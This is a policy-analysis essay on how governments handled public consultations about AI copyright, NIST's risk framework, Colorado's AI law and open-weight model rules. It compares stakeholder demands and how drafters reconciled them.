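The EU already has a rule much like the one the British government abandoned. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for data mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. Courts and regulators have generally taken this to include AI training, though parts of the law remain unclear. The Commission now wants to improve licensing, enforcement and creators' pay while "making it easier for providers of generative AI to access copyright-protected content". Its call for evidence on new legislation closed on 25 June 2026 with 432 submissions.

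For *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026), Open Future, a think tank that promotes open access to knowledge, used a language model to classify every respondent and record its position on a fixed list of issues. Open Future says the counts are best read as orders of magnitude. It did not use the Commission's respondent categories because collecting societies, which license works and collect payments for many rights holders, had variously registered as companies, NGOs and "other".

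Rights holders sent 241 of the submissions, and the AI and technology industry sent 33. Libraries, researchers and supporters of open knowledge sent 65. Individual citizens sent only 23, most of them about something else. Neither EDRi nor BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, took part.

Open Future thinks people probably stayed away because these calls were obscure and technical. If so, that supports the critics who warned the Commission against replacing a full questionnaire with a call for evidence. But one call can't prove this, since nobody seems to have organised a mass campaign around it.

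| Demand | In favour | Opposed, or wanting something weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must disclose each work used in training | 185 | 13 |
| Shared registries and data about who owns which rights | 155 | 25 |
| A mandatory research exception and a right for researchers to republish their work | 73 | 58 |

Rights holders were less united on the central question. About 105 submissions, 95 of them from rights holders, wanted to keep the exception and make the opt-out easier to enforce. Another 72 wanted to take generative AI training out of the exception, so that developers would need a licence by default. Of the 33 technology submissions, 19 wanted to leave Article 4 alone and nine wanted to clarify it. Meta wanted to abolish the opt-out.

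Open Future concludes that the Commission would meet the least resistance by requiring disclosure of individual works, since no other concrete demand had such broad support and such weak opposition. The British experience suggests otherwise, because a large majority there also wanted disclosure and the government still chose voluntary best practice. The 13 opponents in the European count represent the industry that would have to comply, and a count of submissions doesn't measure how hard companies will fight a rule or what it would cost them.

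Open Future also argues that almost every respondent asked the Commission to pursue one of its aims at the expense of the other. A small group instead proposed relaxing control over training and making companies pay when they sell services built on the trained models. The French developer Mistral proposed a levy on commercial AI revenue to cover the first, broad stage of training, with ordinary licences for later uses such as fine-tuning. Open Future itself wants a levy to replace the opt-out. Seven submissions endorsed a levy, while 125 preferred direct licensing deals.

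Open Future calls a levy the only approach in the submissions that could achieve both of the Commission's aims. The case for a levy is that small creators can't negotiate with large AI companies, and it would also reach companies that refuse to sign licences. But creators would be paid without being able to refuse the use of their work, and prior consent was the main issue in 49 submissions. A levy would also partly replace licensing, which the Commission wants to improve. The British government also saw difficulty in finding a rate that every side considered fair.

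### Why the governments responded differently

Both the British government and the White House received large numbers of responses, and both left copyright law as it was. British ministers withdrew a specific proposal they had published and gave reasons, whereas the White House had no copyright proposal to withdraw. The British withdrawal therefore doesn't show that large numbers had more influence there than in the United States.

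Existing law also mattered. British creators were defending an existing rule, so an undecided government could partly satisfy them by doing nothing. European rights holders who object to Article 4 need the Commission to act. In the United States, inaction does not clearly favour either side until the courts decide how far fair use covers training.

British ministers had a legal duty to consider the replies and the White House did not, which explains part of the contrast. That duty helps explain why officials read and reported everything, but not why ministers changed their minds, because they could have considered every objection and still kept option 3.

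Parliament put more direct pressure on ministers. While the consultation was open, the government was trying to pass a data bill, and members of the House of Lords proposed adding copyright provisions to it. The two houses sent the bill back and forth. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*, the eventual compromise required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report by 18 March 2026. Ministers had to consider all four options and make proposals on disclosure, licensing and enforcement.

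Parliament's victory was mostly procedural, because the Lords did not get the copyright rules they had proposed. Still, ministers now had to defend their preferred option in public. The law had passed before the government published any percentages, so the 88% figure can't have influenced the Lords. The same campaign probably produced both the letters and the pressure in Parliament. That fits Judge-Lord's evidence that American campaigns, if they work at all, work through politicians.

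In *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs credit that campaign, which they describe as well-coordinated opposition by high-profile rights holders. Musicians released an album of the sounds of empty studios, and its 12 track titles together formed a protest against the government's plan (IPWatchdog, *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted*, 2025). But American publishers and performers had organised too, so good organisation can't be the whole explanation. British ministers also had few allies, because the developers who stood to gain from option 3 were split over whether it was worth having.

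The administration's prior commitments best explain the American result. Tech Brew (2025) reported in April, three months before the plan, that the administration had already committed to American leadership in AI and to sparing businesses unnecessary burdens. Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The demands the White House adopted served these aims, whereas guardrails, a privacy law or stricter copyright rules could all have put new duties on AI companies.

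The British government also had a prior commitment, since it had said it preferred option 3, and it still gave way. But it had promised to go ahead only if it was confident that the exception would meet its objectives, which included giving rights holders control over their work. Creators could therefore argue that ministers were failing by their own standard, whereas the White House had set no such standard for itself.

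The British reversal probably needed several of these conditions at once: an existing law that favoured creators, allies in Parliament, a weakly supported proposal, and aims that included creators' interests. The thousands of submissions gave ministers a reason they could state publicly. Comparing the two governments cannot show how much each condition contributed, because they differ in too many ways.

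The EU may provide a better test. The Commission will have to explain how it used the submissions, and the European Parliament, which must approve any new law, has already adopted a report that rights holders cite when they argue for stronger rules. Rights holders are well organised, but very few members of the public wrote in. If the Commission still proposes a duty to disclose individual works, that would be evidence that creators can win new rules without thousands of letters.

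## How can one text satisfy opposed demands?

Any proposal the Commission makes on training data will have to address a dispute in which most rights holders and most developers want opposite things. Drafters in that position have fairly few techniques to choose from. The table applies nine of them to an invented dispute between novelists, who want AI developers to list every book they trained on, and developers, who want to publish nothing.

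| Move | What the outcome document could contain |
|---|---|
| Choose a side | Developers must publish the full list |
| Split by scope or threshold | Only developers of the largest models must publish it |
| Grant an exemption with an exception | Small companies are exempt, unless they trained on pirated copies |
| Make the duty voluntary | The ministry encourages developers to publish a list |
| Pass the choice on | A standards body will decide what the list must contain |
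| Promise to monitor | The ministry will review disclosure in two years |
| Use wording each side can read its own way | Developers must provide "meaningful transparency" |
| Name the disagreement | The ministry sets out both positions and leaves the question open |
| Say nothing | No mention of training data |

### What each move costs

A consulting body that chooses a side needs evidence good enough to defend its choice, and the losing side may sue or lobby to reverse it. The British government managed to choose a side on copyright in works made solely by AI, where no large industry opposed its choice.

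The EU AI Act compromises by imposing certain duties only on systems it classes as high-risk. Each side gets part of what it wanted, and the two sides then argue over which systems belong in that category. Someone harmed by a system that narrowly falls outside it benefits little from those duties.

The Act's high-risk list includes systems used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. The Act also exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task, but this exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. These rules are hard for a small company to follow, and the company makes the first judgment about whether its own product qualifies.

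A voluntary duty gives supporters the wording they want without binding opponents. The British plan for "best practice" on training data works this way, but the companies that creators distrust most are probably also the most likely to ignore it.

Passing the choice on to another body mainly causes delay. Under the Act, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn such phrases into technical specifications. They missed the original 2025 deadline. The dispute also continues in committees, where a large company can afford to keep an engineer for years but most charities can't.

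Legislators can offer the losing side a scheduled review instead of the rule it wanted. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Campaigners who wanted longer lists therefore have to gather their evidence again, with no assurance of a change.

A text can satisfy opposed demands by using wording that each side can read its own way. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), for example, NIST wrote that training data may be subject to copyright and should follow "applicable intellectual property rights laws". A publisher can take this to mean that developers need licences. A developer who relies on fair use can also agree with it, because the dispute is about what the applicable law requires.

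Officials seldom acknowledge a disagreement openly, because doing so leaves them without a policy to announce. It is easier to leave the issue out, as the AI Action Plan did with copyright, but then the people who wrote in can't tell whether anyone considered their demand.

### Why vague wording can work

Some scholars think it can be sensible to leave disagreements unsettled. In a 1995 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people settle a particular case without agreeing on the principle behind it. Suppose a trade union and an employers' association both want a person to review any dismissal that software recommends. The union thinks workers deserve a hearing, and the employers want fewer lawsuits. They can agree on a precise rule because neither has to accept the other's reason.

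In vague AI texts, the parties usually do the reverse, agreeing on an abstract word such as "transparency" but disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein also described this pattern, calling it an incompletely specified agreement, and thought that people often manage to write constitutions only because of it. Still, the parties agree on less this way, because they have not settled a single case. Sunstein's main argument supports the rule on dismissals much better than it supports a clause on "meaningful transparency".

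Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity", often credited to Henry Kissinger, for deliberately vague wording that lets opposed parties accept the same text. The standard example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, which followed the 1967 Middle East war. Its English text calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without "the" before "territories". Israel could read this as some of the territories and Arab governments as all of them. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, and governments have argued about the missing word ever since. Negotiators also use such wording in UN texts on AI. It is most useful when the alternative is no agreement and the parties will meet again, and much less useful to a company that must comply with the text next year.

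The third theory comes from Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer's (1989) study of how amateur collectors, trappers, university administrators and scientists built up the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley without sharing a purpose. These groups relied on what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, such as maps and standard forms, which each group could use in its own way but all recognised as the same thing. A trapper could fill in a form about an animal's habitat without caring about the theory of evolution that the museum's director hoped to test with it.

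A standard template for documenting an AI model could work like that form. A vague word on its own probably could not, because it has no fixed part for the groups to share. Star complained in 2010 that people had begun to apply the term to anything open to interpretation.

### Who makes the decision later

One objection is that a vague clause only postpones the decision. Whoever applies the text then has to make it, and that may be an inspector, a judge, a standards committee or the regulated company. Respondents could argue about the draft, but they seldom get a hearing when a compliance officer interprets the final version.

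Lawmakers may also use vague wording to avoid blame, telling each side that it won. After they passed the AI Act with an unclear definition of an AI system, the AI Office had to consult on which software the definition covered. People got a second chance to comment in this case because a public body was applying the text.

The objection has limits, because sometimes nobody knows enough to write a precise rule, and a hospital may understand the dangers of its own software better than a legislator does. A vague clause is easier to defend if it leaves the decision to someone who is better informed and answerable to the people affected. NIST's framework meets the first condition more clearly than the second.

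### How NIST wrote its framework

In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. NIST's announcement (2021) described the planned document as guidance "for voluntary use", so from the start the consultation could not satisfy anyone who wanted binding duties. NIST published its request for information, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), on 29 July 2021 and accepted replies until 15 September. In October it published a summary of the replies and held a workshop. It then asked for comments on a concept paper and two drafts before publishing version 1.0 in January 2023.

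Two disputes recurred in these texts, one over who decides how much risk is acceptable and the other over disasters that are unlikely or hard to measure.

| Text | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Disasters and unmeasured risks |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Dec 2021 | No specific rule; the framework will be "non-prescriptive" | Organisations should consider emphasising unlikely but very harmful effects |
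| First draft, March 2022 | Policies and norms should set thresholds; regulators are among those who can establish them | Passage on unlikely disasters removed |
| Second draft, Aug 2022 | Each organisation has its own tolerance, which policies and norms can influence | Work should stop in some cases of the highest risk |
| Version 1.0, Jan 2023 | Organisations define a "reasonable" tolerance where no guidelines exist | Work should stop where risk is "unacceptable"; an unmeasured risk is not necessarily high or low |

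### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A risk threshold is a value that triggers a response. In notes on the first draft, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade gave the example of a customer service chatbot. A manager might track how many customers a day ask for a human instead, and start a review once the number reaches 20.

NIST declined to set any thresholds itself in the first draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), and commenters disagreed about how much help it should give. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), writing from the University of California, Berkeley, asked for example thresholds and suggested drawing on the risks that the EU's draft AI Act treated as unacceptable. They also wanted NIST to more clearly encourage organisations to avoid systems that pose unacceptable risks to rights, values or safety.

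The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for large technology companies, wrote a day later. ITI (2022) wanted NIST to develop criteria to help organisations judge how risky a use of AI was, but not to classify specific uses as "high-risk". It also wanted organisations to decide which of their systems the framework would cover.

Both sides asked for more guidance but differed on whether it should identify particular uses as too dangerous. In its chapter on risk, NIST changed the wording but gave no example thresholds or criteria. In the first draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST wrote that thresholds "should be set" through policies and norms, and noted that regulators often act on behalf of society. In the second draft (2022), it replaced "thresholds" with "tolerance", meaning an organisation's or stakeholder's own readiness or appetite for risk, and wrote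 only that policies and norms "can" influence it. NIST also added "pro-innovation" to the framework's stated aims.

In version 1.0, NIST dropped the word "appetite" but kept the idea. Under the framework, organisations should follow existing laws and guidelines on risk, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none. One shop could therefore review its chatbot when 20 customers a day ask for a human, while a rival could wait for 200, and both could truthfully report that they follow the framework.

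Both sides could accept this arrangement. Companies were spared a federal list of uses to avoid. In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), the researchers agreed that tolerance would depend on context, including regulation, and asked NIST to keep the passage. The arrangement is close to an incompletely specified agreement. The framework also resembles a boundary object, because every user gets the same vocabulary and the same four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and fills in the values locally.

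The weakness is that an organisation can set its tolerance for a risk that other people bear. A bank knows its lending software well, but a rejected applicant has no say in how many wrongful rejections the bank will tolerate. NIST acknowledges that the risk left over after precautions "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". McClean had criticised the first draft on related grounds, pointing out that companies design their risk programmes to find risks to the company, so adding AI to those programmes would probably leave out harm to everyone else. NIST kept the advice to manage AI risks within an organisation's wider risk programme.

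### What to do about risks nobody can measure

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) discussed unlikely, long-term and very harmful effects. It mentioned "catastrophic risks to society" and the need to ensure the alignment of increasingly powerful systems, which roughly means making sure they do what people intend. NIST left this passage out of the framework's first draft. Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to restore it, because one general-purpose model can underlie products in many sectors and could fail in all of them at once.

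ITI, by contrast, argued that methods for measuring AI risk were still poor, so NIST should state that the inability to measure a risk does not imply "high or infinite risk". It added that missing data should not justify halting the use or development of a technology.

NIST gave something to each side. In the second draft, it told organisations to stop development and deployment in some cases of the highest risk, including where "catastrophic risks are present", until they had sufficiently reduced the risks. The Berkeley researchers also welcomed this. NIST kept the instruction in version 1.0 and added that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that a system poses "either a high or low risk". ITI had asked NIST to guard against the presumption that such a system is dangerous, and the added words also rule out presuming that it is safe. NIST did not put the requested emphasis on unlikely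 disasters back into the chapter on risk.

The two passages are hard to reconcile when someone has to apply both. Suppose a developer can't tell whether its new model would help a person make a biological weapon. Under one passage, the developer should stop if a catastrophic risk is "present", but under the other it may draw no conclusion from its failure to measure the risk. A safety researcher would probably treat a credible route to disaster as a risk that is present, while the developer could answer that nobody has shown one. NIST also changed "the highest risk" in the second draft to "unacceptable negative risk levels" in version 1.0, and an organisation that sets its own tolerance has a large say in what is unacceptable.

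This matters more for powerful models than for chatbots in shops, and NIST later wrote separate voluntary guidelines on the misuse of such models.

### Leaving the trade-offs to users

NIST handled conflicts between desirable qualities in the same way. Its framework lists several characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy, fairness and transparency. In the second draft, NIST wrote that trade-offs are "always" involved and that trustworthy systems should combine a high degree of control over risk with high performance. In version 1.0, NIST changed "always" to "usually" and removed the sentence about combining control with performance.

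NIST writes that when an organisation has little data, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can affect decisions about fairness. Analysis can measure this trade-off but can't determine how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. NIST says organisations should resolve it in a "transparent and appropriately justifiable" way.

An organisation that follows this requirement must give a reason that others can criticise, although NIST does not specify who should see or judge it. On transparency, NIST tells organisations to give people appropriate information about a system and also to consider the need to protect proprietary information. An auditor who wants more documents and a company that refuses to provide them can therefore both cite the same section.

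In the second draft, NIST also narrowed the risks organisations must deal with from all those they identified to only "the most significant". The Berkeley researchers objected that some smaller risks are cheap to fix and that organisations should decide what to do about each one. NIST compromised on measurement in version 1.0, where organisations start with the most significant risks and document any risks they will not or cannot measure. For responses, it kept the narrower approach and referred to high-priority risks.

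ITI also got a qualified concession. It had argued that a system analysing weather data should not have to meet the same requirements as one that recognises faces. In version 1.0, NIST accepted that systems that interact only with other machines and use no sensitive data may deserve lower priority at first, but added that they still need regular assessment because they can affect people indirectly.

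Some of the borrowing is easy to see. NIST adopted a Berkeley sentence about tracking emergent risks (those that appear as a system develops) almost word for word. It also described a lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods", a phrase from ITI's letter. Both groups had criticised the first draft for dividing trustworthy qualities into "technical" and "socio-technical" ones, and NIST dropped the division. NIST did not add the separate "Respond" function for handling incidents that ITI had repeatedly requested. Other commenters may have asked for the same changes, so these matches are only moderate evidence of who persuaded NIST.

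The White House ordered a revision in July 2025, but in August 2026 the online copy of the chapter on risk, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), still contained the 2023 text under a notice that a revised version was in progress. NIST could delete every reference that the order objected to without changing its approach to risk tolerance. It had planned its own review, with formal input from outsiders, for no later than 2028.

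### Colorado lists its disagreements

In May 2024 Colorado gave the voluntary framework some legal force by enacting Senate Bill 24-205, which covers AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or another important service. Companies that developed or used such systems would have to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by the systems. A company that discovered and fixed a violation could defend itself if it had followed the latest version of NIST's framework or a comparable one. Whether a company had broken the law could therefore have depended partly on whether it had followed a framework that lets each company set its own risk tolerance.

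Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with stated reservations, and legislators set up a task force to recommend changes before the law took effect in February 2026. Its members included supporters and critics of the law. In its report of February 2025, the task force sorted the proposed changes by how much agreement it had found. It used four groups:

- changes on which there was apparent consensus
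- changes on which more time and discussion might produce consensus
- changes on which agreement depended on how legislators settled other, connected issues
- changes on which members firmly disagreed

The first group contained a few fairly minor items. The last group included the duty of reasonable care itself, the exemption for small businesses, and whether companies should get a chance to fix violations before the attorney general acted against them.

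This document is much more useful to a legislator than a summary that reports a "strong consensus" on clarity. The third group is especially valuable because it records connections between demands, which officials lose when they count answers one question at a time. But the task force had no power to settle anything, and each side can also see from a list of firm disagreements where the other will not move.

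In May 2025, legislators failed to pass a bill amending the law. In a special session that August, they could not agree on how to divide liability between developers and the companies using their systems, and only postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they repealed it and replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the compulsory impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when they use such systems, explain decisions that go against them, and offer some opportunity for human review.

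The critics won on the duty of care, the most important item on the list of firm disagreements, although consumer groups kept some rights for individuals. The task force had correctly identified this dispute 15 months earlier. It is hard to judge whether its report made a settlement easier, because the approaching start date was also pushing legislators to act. Because of the delays, the 2024 law never took effect, and at the end of 2026 neither version protects a Coloradan rejected for a job by software.

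## How were demands for openness and for capability limits reconciled?

The dispute over open-weight models is harder to write around than most, because a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.

One argument for openness is that it widens access to AI. Small companies and universities can adapt and study an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and a hospital can use one without sending its records to an outside company. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) credits such models with bringing more people into AI research and weakening a few large developers' hold on the market. IBM and the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI, argue that models become safer when outsiders can look for flaws in them. The Alliance adds that strict limits would deter responsible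 developers while less responsible ones carried on.

People who want limits reply that releasing a model's weights is permanent. A company that catches criminals misusing its closed model can block their accounts, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can share copies and strip out the safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model further on new data). If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, somebody would have to discover this before release. People who want limits would therefore rather delay a harmless model's benefits by six months than release a dangerous model that may do harm for years.

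The two sides can accept most of each other's facts, but they disagree about how much danger a released model adds to what already exists and who should have to prove it. Supporters of openness point out that users can talk closed models into ignoring their safeguards too, and that a would-be poisoner still needs materials and laboratory skill. Supporters of limits answer that if officials wait for proof of harm, it may come only after thousands of people have downloaded the model.

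An obvious compromise is a capability threshold, a level of ability (or a proxy for it, such as the computing power used in training) above which extra duties apply, though somebody has to choose that level.

### NTIA recommended monitoring

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA (2024), the Commerce agency responsible, opened the consultation in February 2024 and promised to use the replies in a report to the president. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions and gave people about five weeks to reply. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) found that many respondents answered only a few of the questions, and that some seemed confused by their number and detail.

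| Type of respondent | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Companies | 30 | 9% |
| Universities, research institutions and think tanks | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits | 17 | 5% |
| Trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

These counts add up to 326, not the 332 comments NTIA reported, but the gap is too small to affect the shares. A third of the individuals were anonymous, and they strongly favoured open-source AI. Their support is weak evidence of public opinion, since Aaronson and Moreno found that NTIA made almost no effort to reach people who did not already follow the issue.

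NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, the risk that publishing the weights adds to the risk from closed models and other existing technology. Suppose people commit five serious crimes a year with help from search engines and existing AI models, and would commit six if they also had a new open-weight model. The new model's marginal risk is one extra crime a year, which officials would weigh against its benefits.

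This comparison prevents officials from blaming open models for dangers that exist anyway, but the baseline rises as models add risk. If each of the next nine releases also adds one crime, officials who compare every model with what is already available will find a marginal risk of one each time. By the last release, 15 people will succeed instead of five. An agency needs to track the total as well, which is a good argument for the monitoring that NTIA proposed.

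NTIA considered restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, because the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would prevent researchers and regulators from gathering the evidence they lacked. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect evidence. The government would encourage audits of powerful models, and compel them where appropriate. It would also fund research and keep a list of specific risks. Each risk would have indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses.
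2. Evaluate the evidence. Officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds and measure how far open models lag behind closed ones.
3. Act. If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government could restrict access to some models or use milder measures.

Because released model weights cannot be recalled, NTIA proposes watching the best closed models, whose abilities usually reach open ones later. It calls this delay the "policymaking runway". Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to break into bank systems, and open-weight models usually catch up in nine months. If officials need three months to test the model and agree that it has crossed a threshold, then eight to write a rule, the rule will arrive in December, two months too late. With a delay of a year, they would have had a month to spare.

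The plan therefore depends on a long delay and on officials acting quickly, but NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous ability. The audits of closed models are probably the best part of the plan because they could give the earliest warning.

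NTIA did not say where the thresholds should lie, beyond an illustration in an appendix. It had good reason to distrust simple numerical cutoffs. The president's order covered models with at least "tens of billions of parameters" (the numbers a model learns in training). Meta's Llama 3 8B, with only eight billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion, on several tests.

Supporters of openness got most of what they wanted. NTIA (2024) presented its recommendations in a fact sheet as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available, and the Open Technology Institute welcomed the approach in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024). Supporters of limits got a promise to monitor and an option to restrict later. The promise depended on the next government's willingness to keep it, and President Trump revoked Biden's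 order in January 2025, less than six months after the report.

### Did the comments shape the NTIA report?

NTIA wrote that it had based its findings "in large part" on the comments and two public events. Aaronson and Moreno object that the agency never showed how. In their rating, the American government informed, consulted and acknowledged the public but did not respond to it. Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA, said in a speech on 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed, that the agency had "listened to concerns". Aaronson and Moreno note that he did not say what it had heard.

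The criticism is partly right. NTIA did not publish how many people wanted restrictions or list the demands with its answers, so respondents cannot trace a particular suggestion through to the text. But Aaronson and Moreno go too far when they write that NTIA did not share the feedback, since they chose the United States for their study partly because it had published all the comments. NTIA also wrote that commenters generally agreed on the marginal-risk method, and cited some who endorsed it. It set out arguments for and against each policy, so someone who wanted restrictions can find out why the agency declined to recommend them.

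It is harder to tell whether the comments changed anyone's mind, because NTIA published no draft before the consultation to compare with its later position.

### NIST revised its guidance on misuse

NIST did publish drafts before and after a consultation. Its AI Safety Institute issued *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) on 26 July 2024, four days before the NTIA report. These voluntary guidelines cover deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for example by making weapons, attacking computer systems or producing sexual images of children.

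In this July draft, NIST told developers to release a model's weights "only when misuse risks are adequately managed", which meant at least keeping those risks within the organisation's own risk tolerance. Otherwise the developer should consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release. Two of the possible safeguards NIST listed, returning users to an earlier version of the model and cutting off their access, are unavailable to a developer who has published the weights.

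Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, accused NIST and NTIA, both part of the Commerce Department, of taking "irreconcilable positions". TechFreedom, a think tank that usually opposes technology regulation, wanted separate guidance for open and closed models, with NTIA's marginal-risk method applied to the open ones. Jung was right that several safeguards could not work for open weights, but wrong that NIST's draft mentioned weighing benefits only in a footnote on its last page. NIST told developers to weigh benefits when setting risk thresholds and to compare a model with the other tools available to criminals, which is the core of the marginal-risk method.

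The AI Alliance made similar points and added more practical requests. It wanted NIST to assign responsibilities to everyone in the supply chain, because a developer cannot supervise what thousands of independent companies do with a downloaded model. It suggested that developers of open models set up a channel for reporting harmful outputs. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, also asked for a marginal-risk approach, guidance for different types of model, and more attention to companies other than the original developer.

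Chan and Anderljung, who study AI risk at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked NIST to specify which models counted as "dual-use foundation models" so that developers would know whether the guidelines applied to them.

In January 2025, the institute published a revised draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), with several changes directly relevant to the dispute.

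| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk counts | Developers compare harm with what other tools allow | The whole document applies only to the additional risk from a model |
| Risk too high before release | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
| Risk thresholds | Developers define one for each way a criminal might misuse the model | Developers match safeguards to the abilities they expect the model to have |
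| Releasing weights | Consider when this is appropriate | Consider offering access through the developer's own servers first |
| Misuse after weights are public | Consider other ways to look for harmful patterns | Keep a channel for reports and work with the sites that host models |
| Protecting weights from theft | A general objective | An objective that applies "if necessary" |
| Last resort | Do not develop the model | Delay its development |

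NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* attributes the improvements to comments from more than 70 experts. NIST says it stressed marginal risk and made the guidance more useful to developers of open models. This account is better than NTIA's, but it doesn't name the commenters or list any requests that NIST rejected.

The AI Alliance later announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The table supports this claim, particularly on the reporting channel, marginal risk and theft, but other organisations had asked for some of the same things. One item on the alliance's list, rewards for people who report flaws, was already in the July draft.

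Supporters of limits also got some of what they wanted. NIST added long appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and kept the warning that developers have few options once weights are public. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger safety rules, welcomed several changes that it said matched its earlier feedback. Both sides could therefore claim credit, as they could with NIST's earlier risk framework.

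Advocates of openness gained more overall. NIST removed cancellation from the options before release, along with the advice to define a threshold for each kind of misuse. It did not add the section on the benefits of open models that the alliance wanted, and it kept the wording of Biden's order instead of adopting the sharper definition that Chan and Anderljung wanted.

Staged release is the most substantial compromise in the January draft. A developer first runs the model for users on its own servers, where it can see misuse and shut off access. It publishes the weights, which it cannot take back, only if nothing alarming happens. But a careful criminal could wait for the weights and misuse the model where nobody is watching. Staged release also favors rich companies, because a university group may be able to post the weights online but not pay to run the model for thousands of users.

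As in the risk framework, NIST let each developer set its own risk tolerance, so it never settled how much added risk should stop a release.

The institute released the January draft five days before Trump revoked the order it was partly based on. The second comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The latest evidence that the project is continuing is weak. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), an article for the audit firm BABL AI that was updated in March 2026, still lists the project as active as of August 2025.

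### The EU wrote a threshold into law

The EU settled more of the dispute than either American agency did, and in binding law, but without first holding a public consultation on the question. The Commission's 2020 consultation came before open-weight language models were a political issue, and its 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers heard the arguments mostly in 2023, through open letters, private lobbying and national governments.

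In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt many open-source AI components but not foundation models, whose developers would have the same duties whether or not they published the weights. The following month GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Open Future and other supporters of open development asked for lighter duties suited to how open projects work. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The French developer Mistral, which had published the weights of its first model, was lobbying for light regulation. Groups such as The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, instead wanted duties to rise with a model's capability. Rights holders wanted developers of both open and closed models to disclose their training material.

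Negotiators agreed in December 2023 to divide the duties among these demands.

| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
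| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The division is fairly logical. An open-source developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, so two of the documentation duties would add little. The two copyright duties remain because published weights don't show novelists whose books the developer copied.

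"Systemic risk" refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train, nearly four times the threshold.

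Training compute is easy to check but is an imperfect measure of capability, for much the same reason that NTIA distrusted parameter counts. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, took about a third of the threshold amount. As developers learn to do more with less compute, capable open models can fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold and designate individual models, but neither power would achieve much after a developer has published the weights.

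The exemption also depends on which models count as open source. The Commission consulted developers and others on its guidelines for general-purpose models in spring 2025. The final text, published that July, excludes models whose licences forbid commercial use or restrict companies with very large numbers of users. By that test Meta's Llama licence does not qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Developers who charge for a model can also lose the exemption. "Open-weight" and "open-source" therefore have different legal consequences in Europe, although consultation respondents often use them as synonyms.

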